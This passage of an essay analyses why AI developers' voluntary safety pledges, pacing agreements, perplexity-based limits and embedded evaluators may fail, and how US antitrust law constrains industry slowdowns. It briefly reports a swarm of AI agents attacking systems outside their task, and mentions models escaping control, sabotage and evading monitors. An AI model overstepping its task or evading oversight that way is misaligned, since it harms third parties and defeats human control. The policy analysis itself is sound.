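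Sacks is right that a single company needs nobody's permission to delay a model. Anthropic came closer to following his advice in November, when it delayed training its next model, though it also asked for mandatory checks (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*). His approach also has an advantage over a licensing system because a company can judge for itself which precautions are worth the money.

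But the argument holds only if customers and courts punish haste more than customers and investors punish delay. In the example of A and B, that requires more than a tenth of the market to move to the careful company. A duopoly doesn't change that, because each company can still lose customers to the other. If they agreed to slow down together to avoid this, as Sacks's wording suggests, they would face the competition law he doesn't want to exempt them from.

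### Why rare disasters count for less

Even a market that severely punishes carelessness may not penalize developers for the worst risks. Suppose a developer's model causes two kinds of harm, each costing an average of $1 billion a year. It deletes files and makes billing errors, which cost each of the developer's million business customers $1,000 a year. It also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage, spread evenly over 8 billion people.

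A customer would pay up to $1,000 a year for a model that didn't delete its files. The average person's share of the expected loss from the disaster is only about 12 cents a year, and switching suppliers wouldn't save even that if everyone else kept using the dangerous model. Buyers also find out about deleted files within weeks, but a developer that takes no precautions against the disaster has a 99% chance of going a century without one, and until one happens its record looks as good as a careful developer's.

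Courts correct only part of this. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, it can pay for at most a tenth of the damage from the disaster. Liability for the disaster therefore costs it at most $100 million a year on average, compared with $1 billion for the deleted files if it has to compensate every customer.

Some precautions reduce both harms. A model that reliably follows instructions deletes fewer files and is probably less likely to escape human control. Amodei's synergies are presumably of this kind. But records that help catch criminals mostly protect strangers, which is one reason customers were so unenthusiastic about them.

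Investors get more information about these dangers than the public does. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. That might make it easier for voters to demand rules. But investors can avoid the risks in a prospectus by not buying the shares, and the public has no similar way to avoid the risks in the second one.

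## Promises a company makes on its own

Customers and courts give an AI developer little reason to prevent a rare disaster. Some developers have tried to create a reason themselves by promising what they will do if their models become dangerous or enormously profitable. Such a promise requires almost no sacrifice until the company has a valuable but dangerous model, a rival close behind and years of compute to pay for.

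### Why a sincere promise can fail

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling describes a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise not to, but both men know he would have no reason to keep his word once free, so the kidnapper can't rely on the promise. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something shameful, which the kidnapper could reveal if the victim went to the police. An arrangement like this, which makes breaking a promise either impossible or harmful to the person who made it, is called a commitment device.

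Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a good plan can fail even when nobody has bad intentions. One of their examples is a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. Its best policy is to announce that it will never build dams there. But if people build houses anyway, the best policy from then on is to protect them with dams. People foresee this and build. The government hasn't lied, and its goals haven't changed. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent.

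A company's promise to pause AI development is weak because its incentives can change before it has to keep the promise. A young company may gain a lot by announcing that it will stop if its models become dangerous, because the announcement attracts careful researchers and reassures legislators. By the time a dangerous model exists, the company has customers, lenders and thousands of employees with shares. Even a chief executive who made the promise sincerely may then conclude that stopping would do more harm than good. Rivals can foresee this, so the promise is less likely to persuade them to slow down.

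### When the stakes outgrow the penalty

A self-interested company keeps a promise only if breaking it would cost more than it would gain. Suppose a developer has promised to pause for six months if its models reach a certain level. Breaking the promise would cost it $5 billion in lost staff and customers, and pausing would cost it half a year's revenue. Revenue starts at $1 billion a year and triples annually. These invented figures, in billions of dollars, give the following results:

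| Year | Revenue | Cost of pausing | Cost of breaking the promise | Does it pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 5 | Yes |
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | 27 | 13.5 | 5 | No |

For three years the company could truthfully say that it would pause. But it is most likely to need to pause in the fourth year, because the progress that brings in revenue also makes the models more dangerous. If outsiders had only a 50% chance of noticing a breach, the expected penalty would be 2.5, and the company would break its promise as early as the third year.

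A penalty that grew with the company would keep it to its promise. If breaking the promise drove away customers worth 60% of a year's revenue, it would cost the company 16.2 in the fourth year, more than the pause would.

A company can also rewrite a promise before it falls due, which usually does the company less damage than breaking it. If the embarrassment of a rewrite were equivalent to losing only $1 billion, this company would prefer rewriting to pausing from the second year on. The strength of a promise therefore depends on how much the company would lose by taking the least damaging way out.

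### What makes a promise bind

A penalty deters a company only if it is likely to arrive, which depends on a few conditions:

- The trigger must be clear enough that the company and its critics would agree on whether it has happened.
- Outsiders must be able to check, since companies use their models internally before anyone else sees them.
- Somebody must have both the power to impose the penalty and a motive to do it.

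The promise made by Schelling's kidnap victim meets all of these conditions. It is clear whether he has gone to the police, the kidnapper would soon find out if he had, and a kidnapper facing prison would readily ruin him by revealing his secret. No AI developer has given anyone comparable power to punish it for breaking a promise.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" and set the level a model would need once it had certain dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. The system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards aren't ready in time, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Eleven other companies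 have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI.

The policy had some effect while it was practical to follow. Anthropic (2026) says it pushed staff to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The filters went into service in May 2025 as part of the third safety level.

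Anthropic also kept revising the policy. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, after finishing one three days late. In May 2025, the month the third level first applied, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It said the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and hardly at all from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. That may well be right, but the company loosened a requirement just as it took effect and faced few consequences for doing so.

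Anthropic made a large revision to its safety policy on February 24, 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". It kept its existing safeguards and added a public list of safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments". It also added a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

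Anthropic gave several reasons. If it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The triggers had also proved unclear. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not show that it was high. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish. Some of the later safeguards were more than any single company could achieve alone. RAND, an American research institute, had described security against the most capable government hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also said that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

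Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could mean expensive safeguards or a pause. They disliked the revision at first but came to prefer it, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

Others felt misled. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus, so that it could not change course. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if rivals made no similar commitments. A critic replied in a comment that in almost every conversation he had had with Anthropic's employees, they had called the policy an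 explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, wrote in a discussion titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had never had any faith in the policy.

Karnofsky is right about what the text says, but the critic is more persuasive about commitment. The more binding people think a promise is, the more staff and goodwill it attracts, and Anthropic benefited from readers who overlooked that the text let it back out. Unlike Odysseus, whose sailors tied him up and had orders to ignore him, Anthropic bound itself and could release itself.

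Later versions made smaller changes, which Anthropic (2026) lists on its website. Version 3.1 makes explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but does not require it to do so. Version 3.2 lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for outside review of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

California's SB 53 gives such policies some legal force. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic uses a separate document to meet this requirement. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

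### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version required much less. Williams and Freund quote its condition that another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more careful than that developer.

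The 2026 policy turned this around. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were lax. It now starts from milder ones and promises more only in certain situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
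| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To match them, and to delay if it can't yet |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | No delay |

The last row follows from the first two, though it isn't written in the policy. It describes the most dangerous situation in Armstrong's model of a race.

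A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In November, Anthropic announced that it had reached this level and delayed its next model. The delay was probably voluntary, because with OpenAI and Google so close, the announcement would hardly have obliged Anthropic to delay anything.

A conditional promise can still influence a rival more than an unconditional one. In the original example of companies A and B, if A promises to pace no matter what, B earns 6 by racing and 5 by pacing, so B races. If A promises to do whatever B does, B earns 1 by racing and 5 by pacing, so B paces. A would then be tempted to break its promise and race, but a penalty of just over 1 would stop it.

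For a promise that depends on a competitor's behavior to work, company A has to be able to see what company B is doing, and B has to know what would satisfy A. Anthropic asks for strong evidence about all competitors at the highest level. If there were four of them, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four did would be only 41%. And if A and B each promise to be careful provided that the other is, both can race without breaking their promises, so one of them still has to be careful first.

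### OpenAI's charter and profit cap

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

The clause is well designed in theory, because in Armstrong's model a second team that joined the leader would remove the pressure to cut safety. But OpenAI would have to decide for itself that a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI, which has no agreed definition. The charter gives nobody outside the company a way to enforce the clause. OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the clause, and it has kept competing with Anthropic, which many people would consider a safety-conscious project.

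The cap on profits was more concrete, because accountants could check whether it had been reached. When OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, set up a company to raise money in 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get everything above that. But the cap became harder to keep as OpenAI became more valuable, because new investors wanted shares with no limit. In 2025, SoftBank planned to invest up to $40 billion but reserved the right to reduce that to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Altman argued that a cap made sense when a single company might dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors.

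OpenAI restructured that October, turning its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary, uncapped shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% and the right to appoint and remove the directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the change on conditions. On questions of safety, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, and a safety committee can halt the release of a model. The attorneys general can enforce these conditions in court, but the conditions do more to control releases than research.

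Even a board with full legal control of a company may be unable to make it pause. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees, many of whom expected to sell shares soon, threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The dispute was about whether the board could trust him, not about a pause, but a board that tried to impose a pause would face the same threat.

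### The windfall clause

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies sign a windfall clause, a pledge to give away a large share of any profits that reach a scale no company has ever seen, such as more than 1% of the world's total output. Companies might agree now because they think such profits are unlikely.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds the pledge to Armstrong's model. Without the pledge, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster) give an 80% chance of disaster. If all the teams pledge to give 75% of the prize to causes they value as much as their own profits, a losing team misses out on only the 25% it would have kept. Its enmity falls to 0.25, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. If the teams value the donations only half as much as their own profits, enmity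 falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

The paper's pledge takes effect only if every competitor has signed, so a company risks nothing by signing first. This solves the problem that Anthropic's conditional promises leave open. Profits are also much easier to audit than safety.

The pledge's weak point is enforcement. It costs a company nothing until it suddenly costs trillions of dollars, which is the most extreme case of the pattern in the table of rising stakes. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a company with that much money and such powerful AI might be able to obstruct the courts. No frontier developer is known to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI's profit cap, which lasted six years, came closest.

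### Who could hold Anthropic to its word

Anthropic's policy has no enforcer, but the company's governance structure could in principle provide one. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders together control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Neither this share nor the trust's shares pay their holders anything.

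The trust has formal power, because the directors it chooses could replace a chief executive who broke a promise. Its trustees don't get richer when Anthropic speeds up. But they have no duty to enforce any particular promise, and the 2026 policy only requires the board to consult them before changing it. The trust has a stronger position in one case, because it and the board must both approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that other companies' models are just as dangerous. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

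The founders' share protects them from shareholders who want more speed, so they could slow down without losing their jobs. But it doesn't require them to slow down, and it protects them equally from shareholders who want more caution. Amodei writes in the second part of his essay on pacing that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". The founders could probably keep that promise, but it depends on what they themselves believe.

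Delaware law requires Anthropic to balance profit against its public purpose, but only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty. The public therefore cannot easily take the company to court, and enforcement falls largely to people who profit when it grows.

Employees are in the best position to notice a broken promise. Anthropic now gives most staff its unredacted risk reports, lets them report violations anonymously, and promises not to use contracts that would discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. It had reason to add the last promise, because a forum post discussed in *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses the company of once hiding non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and dropping them only after OpenAI was criticized for something similar.

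### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* and announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The signers conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They charge that it warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and that it courts investors, employees and the public with a reputation for safety although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that suit it.

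The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the founders of the campaign group PauseAI, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the signers rarely agree on anything about AI. Their signatures are therefore evidence of widespread distrust of Anthropic, but not of support for a slowdown, which some signers would oppose.

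The charge about pledges is largely accurate, though "quietly" fits the May 2025 footnote better than the February 2026 revision, which Anthropic announced and explained at length the day it took effect. The charge about self-improving AI matches Mowshowitz's reading of the company's business plan.

Amodei had answered similar criticism four weeks earlier. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. The company had its Mythos models in February but made them generally available only in June, after strengthening its safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. He also cited Anthropic's role in SB 53 and its biological safeguards, which are so strict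 that competitors use them as a selling point against Anthropic.

Decisions that require a company to give something up, such as delaying a release, are better evidence of good intentions than any pledge. But a delayed release doesn't necessarily slow research, and what Anthropic did when it was months ahead is a poor guide to what it would do in a close race. Such decisions also don't bind the company, which makes them voluntarily and can stop at any time.

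The statement can also be read as an attempt to make breaking a promise more damaging to a company. The shares rose on their first day of trading, which suggests little harm with investors, though they might have risen further without the statement. Any effect on recruitment would take longer to appear.

### Does a lone promise only hand over the lead?

Anthropic's main defense is that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take over. The models discussed earlier differ on whether one laboratory's restraint helps. In Gan's, it removes part of the danger even if rivals carry on, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it makes nobody safer unless rivals respond. The defense also assumes that Anthropic is more careful than whoever would overtake it. Every rival can assume the same about itself, and if all the companies act on that assumption, none of them will keep its promises.

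Even if the defense is correct, it only justifies dropping a pause with no time limit. A company with a four-month lead could promise three extra months of testing and still be ahead, though it would lose revenue. Williams and Freund suggest other promises that Anthropic could have made with little sacrifice, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing any model above a certain level, and none of these would have let a reckless company set the pace.

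Amodei's own argument also does not depend entirely on Anthropic staying in the lead. He writes in a footnote that Anthropic can influence other companies' safety practices to some extent even if it isn't the leader, though less powerfully. If so, a company that paused would lose some influence, and that loss has to be weighed against what the pause would achieve, including the alarm it would raise. Williams and Freund argue that a company that actually stopped would show that it took the danger seriously and might move governments to act, whereas reporting high risk and going ahead anyway would get much less attention.

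But a promise that a company won't keep can be worse than none, because legislators who believe that developers will stop by themselves have less reason to pass a law. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano, an early advocate of scaling policies, warned that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. By that reasoning, Anthropic helped the public in February when it made clear that nothing obliged it to stop.

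Anthropic's revision did harm if other companies took it as permission to weaken their own pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that developers which had once broadly prohibited military uses of their models were now working with armed forces. This is what one would expect if voluntary promises last only until they become expensive to keep, though it involved a different kind of pledge and there is no sign that Anthropic's revision caused it.

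Anthropic reached much the same conclusion. In its February policy, it wrote that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably to have third parties judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers. Williams and Freund reply that a company that believes this should be campaigning harder for regulation than Anthropic was.

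## Agreements between rivals, and competition law

If no frontier developer will slow down alone, several could agree to slow down together. The heads of the largest American AI companies began to propose this publicly in September 2026 and have since signed two voluntary declarations. Neither declaration limits the pace of development, partly because the companies disagree about what to limit and partly because US law punishes competitors who agree to hold back their products.

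### From Amodei's essay to the Paris Call

Amodei gave two reasons for the slowdown he proposed on September 12. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger from more capable models.

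Amodei's plan had three steps. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to admitting evaluators. He wrote that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons.

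Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Berkowitz reported that Musk wrote "Dario is right." Trent (2026) says in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Hassabis also agreed within hours. But agreeing with an essay doesn't oblige anyone to slow down.

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* described as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team make sure the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee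 oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

The accord has no penalties, and companies don't have to publish their audits. It also leaves labs free to respond to safer research by racing faster, as they do in Gan's model. In that model, audits that made safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept their original speed. But labs would raise the share of compute they spend on research from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. These figures depend on the assumptions described earlier, and Gan doesn't model how well auditors do their work. An auditor who persuaded a company to shelve a dangerous AI system would reduce the risk in a way Gan's model leaves out.

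In October, Altman took OpenAI's employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The article predicted that developers would have trouble agreeing on any of them. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would warn one another about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

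The same month, Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI without people in charge), and pacing more generally. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed the new law. Anthropic says it has begun to follow parts of the outline voluntarily, but the outline would bind other companies only if Congress enacted it.

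### A limit measured by perplexity

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki proposed the limits on November 22, with perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and is roughly the number of equally likely continuations that remain at each step. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss.

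Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Newer models are below 0.8, where Pachocki says transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear. He prefers loss to ordinary test scores because models master a new test within months.

Under his proposal, companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. For instance, they might agree that nobody will train a model with a loss below 0.70 until monitoring systems catch 99 of every 100 deliberate attempts at sabotage (both numbers are invented). In Leicht's terms, this is a safety gate rather than a speed limit.

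Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and proof of sufficient safeguards before companies pass each threshold. Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair unless companies fix the thresholds and the safeguards in advance. Otherwise, each company could decide, once it reaches a threshold, that its safeguards are good enough, as Anthropic's experience with its own policy suggests it might.

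Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of a limit based on loss. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. Companies can also shift the loss figure. Finally, a limit on loss would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

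oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives examples that show how much loss can fail to measure. The right-hand column is an index of overall capability.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable model in the table. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their index rose from 130 to 140.

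Under this limit, a company would want its model to score badly on the test, the opposite of the usual incentive. It could cheat by leaving certain kinds of text out of the training data or by changing the format of the test. Each company also now measures loss on its own computer code, so outsiders can compare how fast the losses fall but not the losses themselves. A common limit would require testing every company's model on the same text, which someone would have to keep secret from all the companies.

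Kaplan's alternative combines several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Using several measures would make the limit harder to game, but it would also give the companies more to argue about, because a model could be over the limit on one measure and under it on another.

### What embedded evaluators would check

To enforce a limit on loss, an evaluator would have to know about every large training run. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, and its records show 60 serving customers, 20 on safety and 15 on research. The evaluator needs to account for the other 5, since the company could be using them to train a secret model. She would then have to test each new model on text the company has never seen, check the training data for signs that somebody had tried to worsen the score, and test the model again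 after reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to bring in evaluators from several organizations and show them what its internal risk teams see. The evaluators would track how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute.

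An early trial had mixed results. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Rivals who trust METR can rely on its conclusions without seeing that evidence, but the public has less information for judging them.

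The political scientist Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), doubts that such evaluators can be independent. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law makes them, and that monitoring doesn't work without the threat of large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that if they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. If Anthropic's funders match those salaries, he thinks the evaluators may end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. He cites another critic, SE Gyges, who objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

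AI developers could fund evaluators the way American national banks fund their examiners. The banks pay fees to the agency that supervises them, but the agency employs the examiners, so a bank can't dismiss one who finds a problem. For AI, a law would have to set the fee, and somebody other than the developers would have to choose the evaluators.

Karpf's broader charge, that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, is overstated. Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier developer, and Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe models. But Karpf is right that the companies are running the voluntary version now, while the law is only a proposal. He also suspects that Anthropic favors rules that it already follows and its rivals don't. Most companies that ask for regulation probably do this, and it doesn't settle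 whether the rules are good.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American competition law of 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A company can slow down by itself without violating it, but companies that agree to slow down might violate it. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which means weighing an agreement's harm to competition against any benefit to competition.

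Safety has no obvious place in that comparison, as the Supreme Court showed in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do poor work and endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether this was true. It rejected any defense based on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable" and left it to Congress to make exceptions.

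The case for pacing is uncomfortably similar, since it also holds that competition leads to carelessness that harms strangers. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against competition. AI companies would do better to argue that an agreement helps competition, for example because more businesses will buy AI that has passed a common test. That argument is plausible for a testing standard but much harder to make for a limit on how good anyone's product may be.

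Competition authorities have acted against agreements to slow development before, even when they didn't involve price-fixing. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement between AI companies would differ in that it would delay the hazard itself rather than a safeguard, but a court that followed *Professional Engineers* might disregard that difference.

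Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI business on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a complaint made up almost entirely of public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety fears are fake, but they argue that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

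The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down. Companies can reach the same conclusion independently, and they can work together on safety without agreeing on speed. The price cuts and new models that followed in October also don't look like the behavior of a cartel. But losing the case could be expensive for the companies, because a successful plaintiff collects three times the damages and any one defendant can be made to pay the whole amount.

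Competition law can also cause problems for conditional promises. In the example of companies A and B, A does best to promise that it will pace for as long as B does. To a lawyer, that sounds like an offer. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, a printer of advertising inserts, over a similar offer, even though the rival had never accepted it. Valassis's chief executive had used a call with investors to tell the rival on what terms he would end a price war.

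### Four lawful routes

Companies can cooperate legally in several ways, which differ in how much protection they give and in whether they can limit the pace of development.

| Route | Protection from private lawsuits | Can it limit pace? |
|---|---|---|
| Review letter from an agency | None | Only if the agency thinks the limit is lawful |
| Exemption passed by Congress | Yes, within its terms | Yes, if the companies then agree |
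| Government mandate | Yes, for obeying it | Yes |
| Joint standards that leave pace free | Limited | No |

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department or the FTC and ask whether the agency would object. The Justice Department answers in a business review letter and the FTC in an advisory opinion. The agencies can answer quickly, and during the Covid-19 pandemic they promised to respond to urgent requests within seven days. But a favorable answer reflects only what the agency intends at present. Customers could still sue, and a later administration could change its mind.

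Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, preferred such guidance to an exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries that restricted competition "under color of safety justifications". In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against plastic pipe. Another expert feared that technology would soon make an exemption obsolete, and agencies can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

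*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026, before further negotiations. Congress had not enacted an exemption by the time of the September lawsuit. The companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Law360 reported the administration's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out.

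An exemption from competition law would remove the fear of lawsuits and also let the companies sign a binding contract with penalties, which would commit them in a way their separate promises don't. Without an exemption, a company that broke an unlawful pact would owe the others nothing, because courts don't enforce illegal contracts. But an exemption wouldn't require anyone to sign, so a company that preferred to race could refuse.

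A limit set by law binds that company too, and developers need no agreement with their rivals to follow it. Developers may also campaign for such a law together. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961, in a dispute between railroads and truckers, that competitors can jointly lobby for a law even if they want it to hurt someone else. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis could therefore do what the Staffordshire potters did, and ask for a rule that they could not safely agree on in private. Lifland and colleagues suggest that it may be good to start with regulation inside the United States, before any international agreement. The difficulty is political, because the government that would have to impose the limit chose an accord that doesn't contain one.

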